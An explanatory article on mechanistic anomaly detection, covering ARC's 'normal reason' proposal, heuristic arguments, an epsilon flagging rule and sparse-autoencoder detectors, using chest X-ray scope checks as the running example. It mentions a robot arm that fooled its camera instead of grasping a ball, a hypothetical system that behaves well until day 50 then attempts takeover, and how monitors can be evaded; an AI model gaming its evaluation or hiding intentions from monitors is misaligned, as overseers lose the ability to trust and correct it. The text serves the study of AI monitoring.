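# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to recognise out-of-scope cases

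## Scope, unfamiliar inputs and unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method of monitoring machine-learning models. It examines how a model computes its output from its input, and flags an output that was produced differently from outputs of the same kind on trusted examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the idea. Its founder, Paul Christiano, described it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of joint work with Mark Xu. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting what a model has learned but does not show in its answers.) Christiano was mostly concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, but the method might also detect when a system built for a narrow task has received a case outside that task.

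### Why a list of exclusions never ends

Developers might train a model on frontal chest X-rays of adults to score each film for pneumonia and a handful of other lung diseases. The model's *scope* is the set of cases that the developers intend it to handle and trust it with. Any other case is *out of scope*, including a child's chest, a shoulder, a cropped or inverted image, and anything else nobody thought of.

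The makers of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product, trained it on 262,445 adult frontal chest films, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a trial of the tool on children. There are good reasons to keep children out of scope by default. They make up under 1% of one large public collection of chest films and about 3% of another, and *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* warns that systems trained on adults may generalise poorly to them. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared another product, ChestView US, in February 2025 for adults only. According to the clearance document, FDA (2025), the software returns images under the header "OUT OF SCOPE" when an exam falls outside the approved uses or lacks necessary information. ChestView accepts side views as well as frontal ones, so a side view can be out of scope for one chest model and in scope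 for another. People decide where that boundary runs, which is a problem for any method that tries to infer it from the data or the network.

Without a check for out-of-scope inputs, a model produces a prediction for them as usual. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested a widely used chest model on X-rays of other body parts. The model rejected none of them and, in the example behind the paper's title, reported lung disease in a knee. A hospital can send a chest model the wrong X-ray because staff label images by hand and a patient may have had several body parts X-rayed. If the hospital uses the model's scores to order the radiologists' queue, a confident false finding on a knee can make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer.

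A list of everything the model must refuse would be hard to complete. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the excluded cases into three kinds: images unrelated to the task, images prepared wrongly (blurred, or taken from the side), and correctly taken images of a kind missing from the training data, such as a film showing an unseen disease. Examples of the first two kinds are easy to list, but the list of unseen diseases has no natural end. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* gives the example of interstitial lung disease, which may not trigger a pneumonia detector, and argues that building a detector for every abnormality a clinic might meet is impractical, since each one generally needs a large labelled dataset.

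Some exclusions are discovered only by accident. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked through the images by hand after their analysis and found that the emergency department of one New York hospital had stored its films with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A list of exclusions written beforehand would probably not have included this.

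One could instead describe what the model accepts, such as adult frontal chest X-rays. This would exclude shoulder X-rays if the labels are right, though Zech and colleagues found inconsistent frontal and side labels in two of their three hospital collections. It would not exclude an adult frontal chest X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data, because that X-ray still fits the description.

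### Unusual inputs

The standard alternative to a list is *out-of-distribution detection*. The "distribution" is the population that the training examples come from, and the detector is meant to identify inputs that come from elsewhere. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual method, which is to compute a score for each new input and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold.

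One popular score is the model's own confidence, on the theory that a low top probability signals a strange input. Another uses the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. For each class *c*, the detector stores the average activations μ_c of the training examples, along with a covariance matrix Σ that records how activations vary together. A new input *x* with activations *e(x)* then gets the score

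min over *c* of (*e(x)* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e(x)* − μ_c),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A departure counts for more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary.

Like any anomaly detector, a mechanistic one needs a reference collection of normal cases. This is the *trusted set*, made up of examples that people know to be in scope and believe the model handles by acceptable means. The detector raises a *false alarm* when it flags a case the model could safely have handled, and a *missed case* is an out-of-scope case that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold for flagging gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case higher than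 a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

Detection methods do well on crude mistakes. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) applied the Mahalanobis distance to a chest model's intermediate layers and reached 0.99 on films of the wrong orientation or anatomy. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) picked out side views among frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy. But the choice of score matters a good deal. On films of other body parts, Wollek and colleagues measured 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance and only 0.726 for a score based on the model's strongest output. Cao and colleagues found no method whose accuracy on chest films with unseen diseases was significantly better than chance across their repeated trials.

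A detector with respectable accuracy can still raise many false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for adult chest X-rays that caught 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays and 85.4% of children's chest X-rays. In the test on children's X-rays, it correctly passed 85.1% of the adult ones. Suppose a clinic takes 100 chest X-rays a day, four of them of children. At those rates, the detector would flag three or four of the children's X-rays and about fourteen of the adults', so roughly four in five flags would be false.

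The same detector flagged 85.2% of films from PadChest, a Spanish hospital's collection. PadChest includes some children and some side views, so some of those flags may have been correct. But coming from a different hospital is no reason to refuse a film, and the detector flagged PadChest films about as often as films of children. It was measuring unfamiliarity, which has many causes, and the developers may not care about most of them.

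### Unusual mechanisms

Christiano's proposal changes what the detector measures. A model's *mechanism* for a given output is the part of its internal computation responsible for that output. Suppose *f(x)* is some property of the output, here the pneumonia score for film *x*, and *D* is the trusted set, on which *f* varies around an average E[*f*]. For a new film *x\**, the detector has to work out how much of the deviation *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from something new.

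Suppose the average score is 0.1 and the new film gets 0.9. If the features that respond to cloudy patches in the lung account for nearly all of the 0.8 difference, the score is high for the normal reason. If they account for little of it and most comes from lettering in the corner of the film, the output is a *mechanistic anomaly*, even if the film looks ordinary. An *input anomaly* is an input unlike those seen before, regardless of how the model handles it. Christiano points out that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

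| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary adult frontal film, scored from lung features | An ordinary-looking film, scored from a hospital's text marker |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A film from a new scanner, scored from the same lung features | A shoulder film, scored from whatever features happen to respond |

The method looks most attractive for the new scanner. Its films differ in contrast and grain from anything in the training data, so an input detector is likely to flag them. A mechanistic detector should accept a film if the usual lung features still produce the score.

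The text marker shows the opposite advantage, and the example is fairly realistic. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of films from these two sites, and the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were among its strongest cues. That network was not a pneumonia model, so its cues do not prove that a pneumonia model used the markers. A further experiment showed that pneumonia models relied partly on something that identified the hospital. The researchers kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but shifted nearly all of it to Mount Sinai. Models trained on this mixture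 scored 0.899 on new films from the same two hospitals, against 0.739 for models trained on a balanced one. At a third hospital, their score fell to 0.641, while the balanced models scored 0.732.

A film scored from its marker belongs in the right-hand column only if lung features determined the trusted films' scores. If markers determined those scores too, reading the marker is the usual mechanism and there is nothing to flag. The shoulder film's mechanism is presumably unusual, but bone edges might activate the same features that respond to shadows in the lung, in which case the film would belong in the left-hand column.

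So an out-of-scope case is not the same thing as an unfamiliar input or an unusual mechanism. The children's films that Zamzmi and colleagues used came from patients aged up to 18, and some closely resembled adult films. A chest model would probably read a seventeen-year-old's film as it reads an adult's. The input is familiar and the mechanism usual, but the case is out of scope because the label restricts the product to adults. Conversely, the model might correctly score an adult with rare anatomy using a mechanism that it never needed on the trusted films. That reading would be a mechanistic anomaly even though it was correct. The marker film is a borderline case even on paper, because the developers meant the model to read films of exactly that sort, but nobody should trust the result. A mechanistic anomaly is at best evidence about scope, and experiments are needed to show how good that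 evidence is.

### Two senses of "world model"

The attraction of all this is that it might spare the designer a "world model", but that phrase covers two different things.

One is a *model of the excluded cases*, a description of what lies outside the task that designers write down or train a separate system to learn. It clearly helps. Wollek and colleagues' best detector learned from X-rays of other body parts and from everyday photographs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999; with a few thousand photographs alone it reached 0.913. Li and colleagues show why such knowledge is hard to replace. When they used examples of the excluded images to choose which dimensions of the activations to measure, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one of their networks, the dimensions that worked best for one excluded dataset made detection worse on others,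 so preparing for the wrong exclusions may be worse than preparing for none.

The other "world model" is whatever the network has learned about the world. In ARC's standard example, a model predicts camera footage of a diamond in a vault, and it may have to represent a theft internally to predict what the cameras will show. A chest model might carry information about a patient's age or hospital even though it wasn't trained to predict either. A monitor could use differences in these internal representations without anyone having described them.

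Mechanistic anomaly detection cannot use differences that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Monitoring the mechanism would not help if the network processes dogs exactly as it processes cats.

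The central question is whether a trusted set and the network's own computation are enough to recognise out-of-scope cases, or whether someone must supply a model of the excluded cases. ARC hopes they are enough. It proposes explaining why the model produces an output on trusted cases, then flagging any case where that explanation fails. Some interpretability researchers think even an unlabelled map of the normal computation would be enough. The main objection, which Christiano raises himself, is that a harmless new way of getting a result may look as anomalous as a harmful one, so telling them apart would require knowledge of the excluded cases. Some out-of-scope cases, like the seventeen-year-old's film, may also involve no unusual mechanism.

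## The Alignment Research Center's view: the normal reason marks the scope

ARC proposed checking new outputs against an explanation of the trusted ones, though not with X-rays in mind. Its own example shows more clearly how this might work without a list of exclusions.

### The diamond in the vault

Suppose someone keeps a diamond in a vault with several cameras and wants to choose between security plans. They have a model that is very good at predicting what the cameras will record over the next hour, and a plan looks good if the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera at the end. But a thief who takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras can produce the same footage.

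ARC assumes that the owner has a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The model's predictions for these situations follow a specific pattern: millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, and that image is consistent across camera angles and from frame to frame. ARC wants an explanation of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce the pattern, without relying on the fact that training pushed the model to match reality. It writes this explanation as π and calls it the "normal reason".

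If the model simulates physics in detail, π might be roughly that the cameras pick up light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, and the image doesn't change because the arrangement doesn't. When the owner considers a new plan and the model again predicts a diamond on camera, the detector tests whether π still explains the prediction. π no longer explains it if the simulated events include a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image then stays the same because the thief picked an object that reflects light like the original. π also fails if the thief plays a recording to the cameras, because the image then doesn't depend on light from the vault.

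Even a replica identical down to the position of each atom would not satisfy π. The diamond normally lasts because small disturbances can't shift its atoms out of place. Swapping in the replica is an enormous disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement, so the usual argument for stability doesn't apply. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason. If some action did preserve the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

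The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to describe fakes, recordings or replicas to the detector. A trick that nobody has thought of would fail the same test, provided that the model's own simulation includes it. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, made the same point in a 2023 interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. The detector would only check whether the system still does the type of thing it did in training, without looking specifically for deception or hacked sensors. Xu thought this was "maybe an easier thing to do, maybe not".

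Checking the results is no substitute, because results can mislead. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's work, describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this trick. But Neyman worries that a sufficiently advanced system could find loopholes in any set of cameras, and then only its internal computation would differ between success and deception.

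Good behaviour on the trusted set can also depend on a condition that later lapses. Filan raised the case of a system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. If training ends on day 40, the system will have behaved well throughout. Xu replied that any full explanation of this good behaviour must include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails and the detector can flag the case without predicting what the system will do. A chest model might contain a less dramatic example, such as a group of features that respond to lettering but never affected the score of a trusted film. The explanation of the trusted scores would rely on those features staying inactive, and it would fail on the first film that activated them.

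Unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily break the explanation. If a model has learned to add and then receives numbers larger than any it has seen, it may still add them by the same algorithm, and Xu would not want these cases flagged. He admits that the rule about constants can also give the wrong result, for example when a system trained before 2024 first receives a date containing that year.

### How much of the output the normal reason covers

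A real model's output usually has several causes, so the test has to come in degrees. For a new input *x\**, ARC wants to know how much of the deviation from the average on the trusted set *D* comes from normal reasons. As a share, in the earlier notation, this is

(the part of *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] that comes from normal reasons) / (*f(x\*)* − E[*f*]).

In an invented example, a chest X-ray model outputs *f* = *u* + *v*, where *u* depends on cloudy patches in the lung and *v* on lettering. On the trusted films the two vary independently, *u* with a standard deviation of 1 and *v* with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of *f* is then 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and *u* alone explains 99% of it. On a new film, *f* is 5 above its mean, with 0.5 of that coming from *u* and 4.5 from *v*. The reason that explained nearly all the variation on trusted films explains only 10% of this deviation. Xu treats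 that kind of mismatch as the warning sign.

An ordinary outlier detector would catch this film too, since *v* is 45 standard deviations from its average. But it would also react to a new scanner's grain if the grain changed some activation, even one that doesn't affect *f* and therefore doesn't affect the fraction above.

Neyman gives two reasons for not simply looking for outliers among the activations. Naive methods treat every direction as equally important, though some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. An anomaly also may not show up in any single direction, since it might lie in the product of three activations that each look normal. He would instead find the features that explain the model's good performance on *D* and use only those to predict its performance on *x\**. If the model does better than predicted, something else must have contributed, and the detector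 flags the case.

### Heuristic arguments

Anyone can read the explanation off the invented model's formula, but nobody can do that with a network that has millions of weights. A mathematical proof is too much to ask for, so ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from the weights of a physics simulator that diamonds tend to stay where they are. It looks instead for a *heuristic argument*, which is weaker than a proof. A heuristic argument estimates how a computation behaves by treating quantities as independent until somebody points out a reason not to. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the idea.

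Imagine that the diamond sits on a pressure plate. Let *A* equal 1 when the camera looks right and 0 otherwise, and let *B* do the same for the plate. Each looks right 90% of the time. If the two were independent, both would look right together 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Suppose that in fact they do so 90% of the time. The general formula is

E[*AB*] = E[*A*] E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*),

so the covariance must be 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09.

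Over many observations, a gap of that size needs an explanation, and the obvious one is a common cause. Let *Z* equal 1 when the diamond is in the vault, which is 90% of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the camera and the plate both report *Z*, their covariance equals the variance of *Z*, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the diamond accounts for the whole gap. A wire from the plate to the camera would give the same figures, so statistics alone couldn't rule it out. This is why ARC wants the explanation to draw on the model's structure as well as its outputs.

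The procedure combines an *estimator*, which makes a default guess by presuming independence, with a heuristic argument, which lists places where that presumption fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example, a circuit that outputs 1 when "*x*₁ and *x*₂" and "*x*₂ and *x*₃" are both true. If each input is true half the time, each pair is true a quarter of the time, and the default guess is 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because *x*₂ appears in both pairs. An argument that lists this shared input lets the estimator correct its guess.

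For a neural network, the estimator works through the layers in order, using the averages of the inputs to estimate the averages in the next layer, and so on up to the output. Tracking only averages quickly leads to errors. For example, a quantity that is positive as often as it is negative can average zero even though its square does not. So the estimator also tracks variances and covariances, and then correlations among three or more quantities. Each addition makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation. ARC has mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, as another possible way to define an explanation.

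ARC requires the estimate to be *mechanistic*, meaning roughly that it must follow from the structure of the computation and never from the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose the default guess for the average of a function of *n* bits is 0, and someone then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Extrapolating from this sample would give an average of about 1. ARC wants the estimator to give 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results provide no structural reason to change the guess for the other inputs.

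An anomaly detector needs an explanation that can fail. "The model scored 10,000 trusted films sensibly, so it will probably score the next one sensibly" is a decent statistical argument, but it applies equally well to a film the model scored from its lettering, so it can't single that film out. An explanation that goes through cloudy patches can fail on such a film, and the failure indicates that the model scored it for a different reason.

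ARC expects an algorithm, rather than a person, to use these explanations, which it thinks could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The designer therefore does not have to name the model's mechanisms, but nobody can go through π and remove the bad ones.

### A rule for flagging when nobody knows which reasons are bad

The best explanation of the model's predictions on the trusted set will probably include some bad reasons. Even if no trusted example involves tampering, tampering may contribute slightly to the explanation because the model has to assign it some probability. ARC therefore assumes that whoever prepared the trusted set was careful enough that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the effect.

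In the simplest case there are *N* separate reasons, and reason *k* produces the effect with probability *p_k*. A set *S* of reasons is *plausibly good* if

Σ_{k in S} *p_k* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p_N*).

As far as anyone knows, any such set could be the complete set of good reasons. For a new case, the detector calculates how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains and keeps the lowest figure. If that figure is low, at least one plausibly good set explains little of the effect, so the detector flags the case.

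Under ARC's assumption, this rule never misses a case that is due entirely to bad reasons. The true list of good reasons covers at least 1 − ε of the effect, so it is one of the sets the detector tries. That list explains none of the bad case, so the lowest figure is zero. This caution also causes false alarms.

Suppose four reasons account for all the high pneumonia scores on a trusted set. The figures are invented. For a new film whose high score comes entirely from the reason in a given row, the last two columns give the lowest share that any plausibly good set explains.

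| Reason for the high score | Share of high scores on trusted films | Lowest share explained, ε = 1% | Lowest share explained, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patches in the lung | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| A netlike pattern from rarer infections | 9.5% | 100% | 0% (flag) |
| Lettering in the corner | 0.5% | 0% (flag) | 0% (flag) |

At ε = 1%, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99% of the high scores. It can leave out the lettering, since the other reasons cover 99.5%, but not the netlike pattern, since coverage would then fall to 90.5%. So the detector flags only films scored from lettering. At ε = 10%, a set needs to cover only 90% and can omit the netlike pattern as well, so the detector flags those films too. Some high scores will have mixed causes. If half of a score comes from cloudy patches and half from lettering, the lowest share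 at ε = 1% is 50%, and the developers have to decide whether that is low enough to flag.

Any ε from 0.5% to just under 9.5% gives the right answer here. The developers have to know that bad reasons are rare, but not that lettering is the bad reason, or even that the model can respond to lettering. That rarity may be hard to establish. The owner of a diamond can open the vault to check that it is there, but a radiologist who confirms that a trusted film shows pneumonia has not confirmed that the model found it in the lungs. If lettering were behind 30% of the trusted high scores, it would go undetected at any small ε.

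The rule can also raise false alarms when behaviour has many small causes. ARC gives the example of a model with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay put, with ε set to one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one of them. If the diamond appears safe because of "object permanence type 79927168" alone, the detector can't distinguish that from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggests making ε smaller or asking the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed more like the normal ones.

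A smaller ε could be hard to achieve for a network full of small heuristics. With 1,000 equally important reasons, ε would have to be under 0.1% to rule out omitting any of them. The problem eases if the reasons work together. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 contribute equally to a film's score. At ε = 1%, a plausibly good set can omit ten reasons, but even if all ten are among the 50, the remaining 40 explain 80% of the score.

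All this depends on what counts as a part of the explanation. ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject any case. With terms of a sum, leaving out "cloudy patches" to avoid explaining one new film also leaves 60% of the trusted high scores unexplained, so the set no longer qualifies. A freely chosen classifier could accept every trusted film and reject only the new one, so it would count as plausibly good without explaining the new film. Because this would work for any new film, the detector would flag every new film.

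The false alarms should be easiest to control when new cases keep coming from the same population as the trusted set, as they might in a clinic with settled routines. Xu told Filan that it would then be acceptable to flag every mechanism that had not appeared before. With a million trusted examples, a new mechanism can't be much more common than one in a million, or it would have turned up already. People have to judge only the strange mechanisms that actually occur, and they add the harmless ones to a whitelist.

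Xu's bound is right for any single mechanism but too optimistic for all of them together, because the chances of many rare ones add up. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, estimates the chance that the next case involves a new mechanism as the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the number of examples. If 10,000 mechanisms had each appeared once in a million films, about one new film in a hundred would involve a new one. That rate might still be tolerable in a clinic, but it is 10,000 times higher than one in a million.

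### Where the idea stands

In 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. It has since moved away from anomaly detection. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing", though he thought the approach would probably achieve a lot if it worked at all.

By 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as one can by running it on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. ARC wanted such estimates mainly to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic, when catastrophes are too rare to turn up in samples. Anomaly detection survived as a supporting idea. Let *M* be the model, and let *C* be a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output looks catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. A second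 detector, *A*, outputs 1 if *C* gives 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would then train *M* to minimise

E[max{*C(M(x))*, *A(x)*}],

so that an output has to look harmless, and look harmless for the usual reason, to escape the penalty. The plan assumes that *C* is good enough that *M* could fool it only on purpose. It also gives the anomaly detector a different job, since it now shapes the model during training as well as watching it afterwards.

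In June 2026 ARC published an overview of its research by Mike Winer, who stresses that he is speaking for himself. The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says the work is "mostly on the back burner". Winer thinks the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He believes that if it did work, it would solve both deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only until it can get away with something else) and reward hacking (a model earning its reward by a trick).

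The worked example is well defined only because it begins with a finished list of separate reasons and their probabilities. Xu doubts that real programs come with such a list. He expects layers of mechanisms that split and interact, too tangled for anyone to pick out seven distinct ones. In 2022 ARC was optimistic that the ε rule would extend to such explanations, but Winer's assessment suggests that ARC has not yet worked out how.

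Winer's post is the latest on ARC's blog, and the organisation's public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, concerns estimates for networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back as executive director to advance its research agenda. He still believes that explanations of a model's behaviour would help developers define what to train for in terms of causes. He writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because the fundamental bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

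Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have a strong record of eventually explaining surprising results. Xu discussed an awkward case with Filan, though: Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Treating *n*-th powers as randomly scattered numbers predicts this for *n* = 4 and above. For cubes it predicts infinitely many solutions, and the argument that corrects this prediction is more or less the full proof. Xu wasn't sure whether this counted for or against ARC's belief that explanations need not be much longer than the thing they explain.

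Christiano's other bet is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete, at about 10%. In the discussion below the post, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo, a collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone. According to the ARC overview, one of its best results so far is an algorithm that beats sampling, on average, for a standard type of network with random weights, which has not learned any way of reading an X-ray.

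A partial explanation would not be enough for the ε rule. If π accounted for only 80% of the high scores on trusted films, no part of it could reach the 99% required when ε = 1%. Developers could relax the requirement, but then they couldn't tell whether a film that π failed to explain scored high because of a new mechanism or because of an old one that π had left out.

Even a complete explanation could be used for the diamond only if someone picked out "the diamond is there" as the cause of what the cameras and other sensors normally show. Christiano has some ideas about why that should work, but he calls them "far from a complete story".

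## The interpretability view: an unlabelled map of normal computation is enough

Nobody can yet write the kind of explanation ARC wants for a trained network. Some researchers would settle for a map of the parts of the network that matter on trusted cases. They would flag any new case whose output depends on parts outside the map.

The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner, 2024) describes anomaly detection as similar to interpretability, except that it doesn't require human understanding.

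### A map without labels

Jenner, an AI safety researcher, argues from a simplified version of the diamond in the vault. The model first predicts which of three things will happen: the diamond stays, a thief takes it and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, or a thief takes it and leaves no screen. From this it predicts the camera image. The first two outcomes give the same image, so the output doesn't show which one the model predicted, but the model represents them separately in the first step.

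Suppose researchers study this network only on plans that they know involve no tampering. They find the part that represents a safe diamond and trace how it leads to the predicted image. They don't know what some other parts do, because those parts never made a difference on these plans. Then, on a new plan, the network again predicts an image of a diamond, but the parts they understand can't account for it. Some unknown part must have had an important effect. The researchers can flag the plan without knowing that this part represents a screen.

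Jenner's last step is to remove the labels. The test uses only a list of the parts that matter on trusted cases and a check on whether those parts suffice to produce the new output. It never uses the fact that one part represents a safe diamond, so an algorithm could draw the map and nobody would have to interpret it.

For a chest X-ray model, the map would contain the parts of the network that turn cloudy patches into a pneumonia score. If a shoulder X-ray got a high score through other parts of the network, the detector would flag it, even without any earlier examples of shoulder X-rays.

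Mechanistic anomaly detection requires much less than full interpretability. Researchers don't have to work out what each part of the network does or study how it handles excluded cases. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) consider completely reverse-engineering a large network intractable in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A detector only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active, and people can then examine that case with interpretability tools. Progress is also easier to measure. Jenner points out that researchers can test a detector on planted anomalies, whereas it is hard to score how well someone understands a network.

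The map still has to be the right size. The whole network is trivially a complete map, but a detector using it would never flag anything. A map that is too small would cause false alarms, because networks often have more than one route to the same output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a feature, number 622, that is active when a language model is about to produce the name "Mary", and warns that a monitor watching this feature would miss cases where the model produces "Mary" through other features. An anomaly detector whose map contained only the usual route would instead flag a harmless backup route the first time the model used it.

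Jenner suggests flagging a new case if any map accounts for the trusted cases but fails on the new one. This is close to ARC's ε rule, and it would presumably also raise false alarms when a behaviour has many small causes.

People can't read an unlabelled map, or one of ARC's explanations, to find and remove a bad mechanism that was already active on the trusted cases. Jenner accepts that a detector needs something more, possibly interpretability, to generalise from easy trusted cases to harder ones that people can't check.

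### From activations to circuits

Jenner says there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers use methods that approximate the map of normal computation to varying degrees.

The least ambitious method fits a probability distribution to the activations on trusted cases. The Mahalanobis distance is the Gaussian version. Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted films, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a new film from the average is then

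(*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

For the point (1, 1) this is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. For (1, −1) it is 3.8/0.19 = 20. At both points, each activation is only one standard deviation from its average, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But *a* and *b* normally rise and fall together, and at (1, −1) they move in opposite directions. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45 on trusted films, so a difference of 2 is roughly 4.5 standard deviations from its average.

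A broken correlation can indicate an unusual mechanism, because two parts that normally respond to the same thing no longer do. Neyman's objection still applies, though, since the distance doesn't account for whether *a* or *b* affects the output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues add that attackers can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. That matters less when the out-of-scope input is an accident, such as a hospital sending a shoulder film to a chest model.

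A more ambitious method replaces the raw activations with learned features. Individual neurons make poor units for a map because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. One neuron may then take part in many unrelated features, and a map drawn neuron by neuron would soon cover most of the network. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features. It rewrites the activations **a** as

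**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where each **d** is the direction of a learned feature and each *z* is how strongly that feature is active. The list of features is long, but training forces nearly all the *z* values to zero for any given input.

A simple detector could list the features that are ever active on the trusted set, then count how many others become active on a new case. But if developers train the autoencoder only on the trusted films, any feature that is never active on them will have learned nothing useful. To get a feature for shoulder joints, they would probably have to train it on a broader collection of X-rays. Nobody would need to label that collection or sort it into included and excluded cases, but somebody would still have to supply it, so the method would still depend on having some examples from outside the scope.

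Two recent detectors avoid this by training their autoencoders only on familiar images and measuring how strongly the features respond. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on several layers of networks that classify photographs into 1,000 categories. For each new image, they compared the active features with the average for the category the network had predicted. They tested this on eight collections of images outside those categories. On a vision transformer, a common type of image network, the average AUROC was 0.924, against 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of the older methods. On another network, the gap was much smaller, with 0.896 against 0.893 for the best older method.

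The detector used no labels. The researchers had GPT-5.5 name the features only to help people understand why an image looked unfamiliar. This supports the claim that detection can work without labels, but it doesn't necessarily show that the detector detects mechanisms. The researchers counted flagging corrupted versions of familiar images as a success. A mechanistic detector might be right to accept those images, just as it might be right to accept films from a new scanner.

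Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, found evidence that a detector which only looks for new features might miss some out-of-scope cases. They gave a vision transformer photographs from iNaturalist, a collection outside its training categories. The photographs it classified as plant pots activated the same core features as real plant pots, only more weakly, and barely activated the core features of an unrelated category.

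Oh and colleagues instead compare how the activation is divided among a category's core features. Suppose three features normally account for 60%, 30% and 10% of it, and in a new image they account for 40%, 30% and 30%. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.17.

An image that activates features in the usual proportions scores 0, even if every feature is only half as active as normal. So the score would miss an out-of-scope image that activates the usual features weakly but in those proportions.

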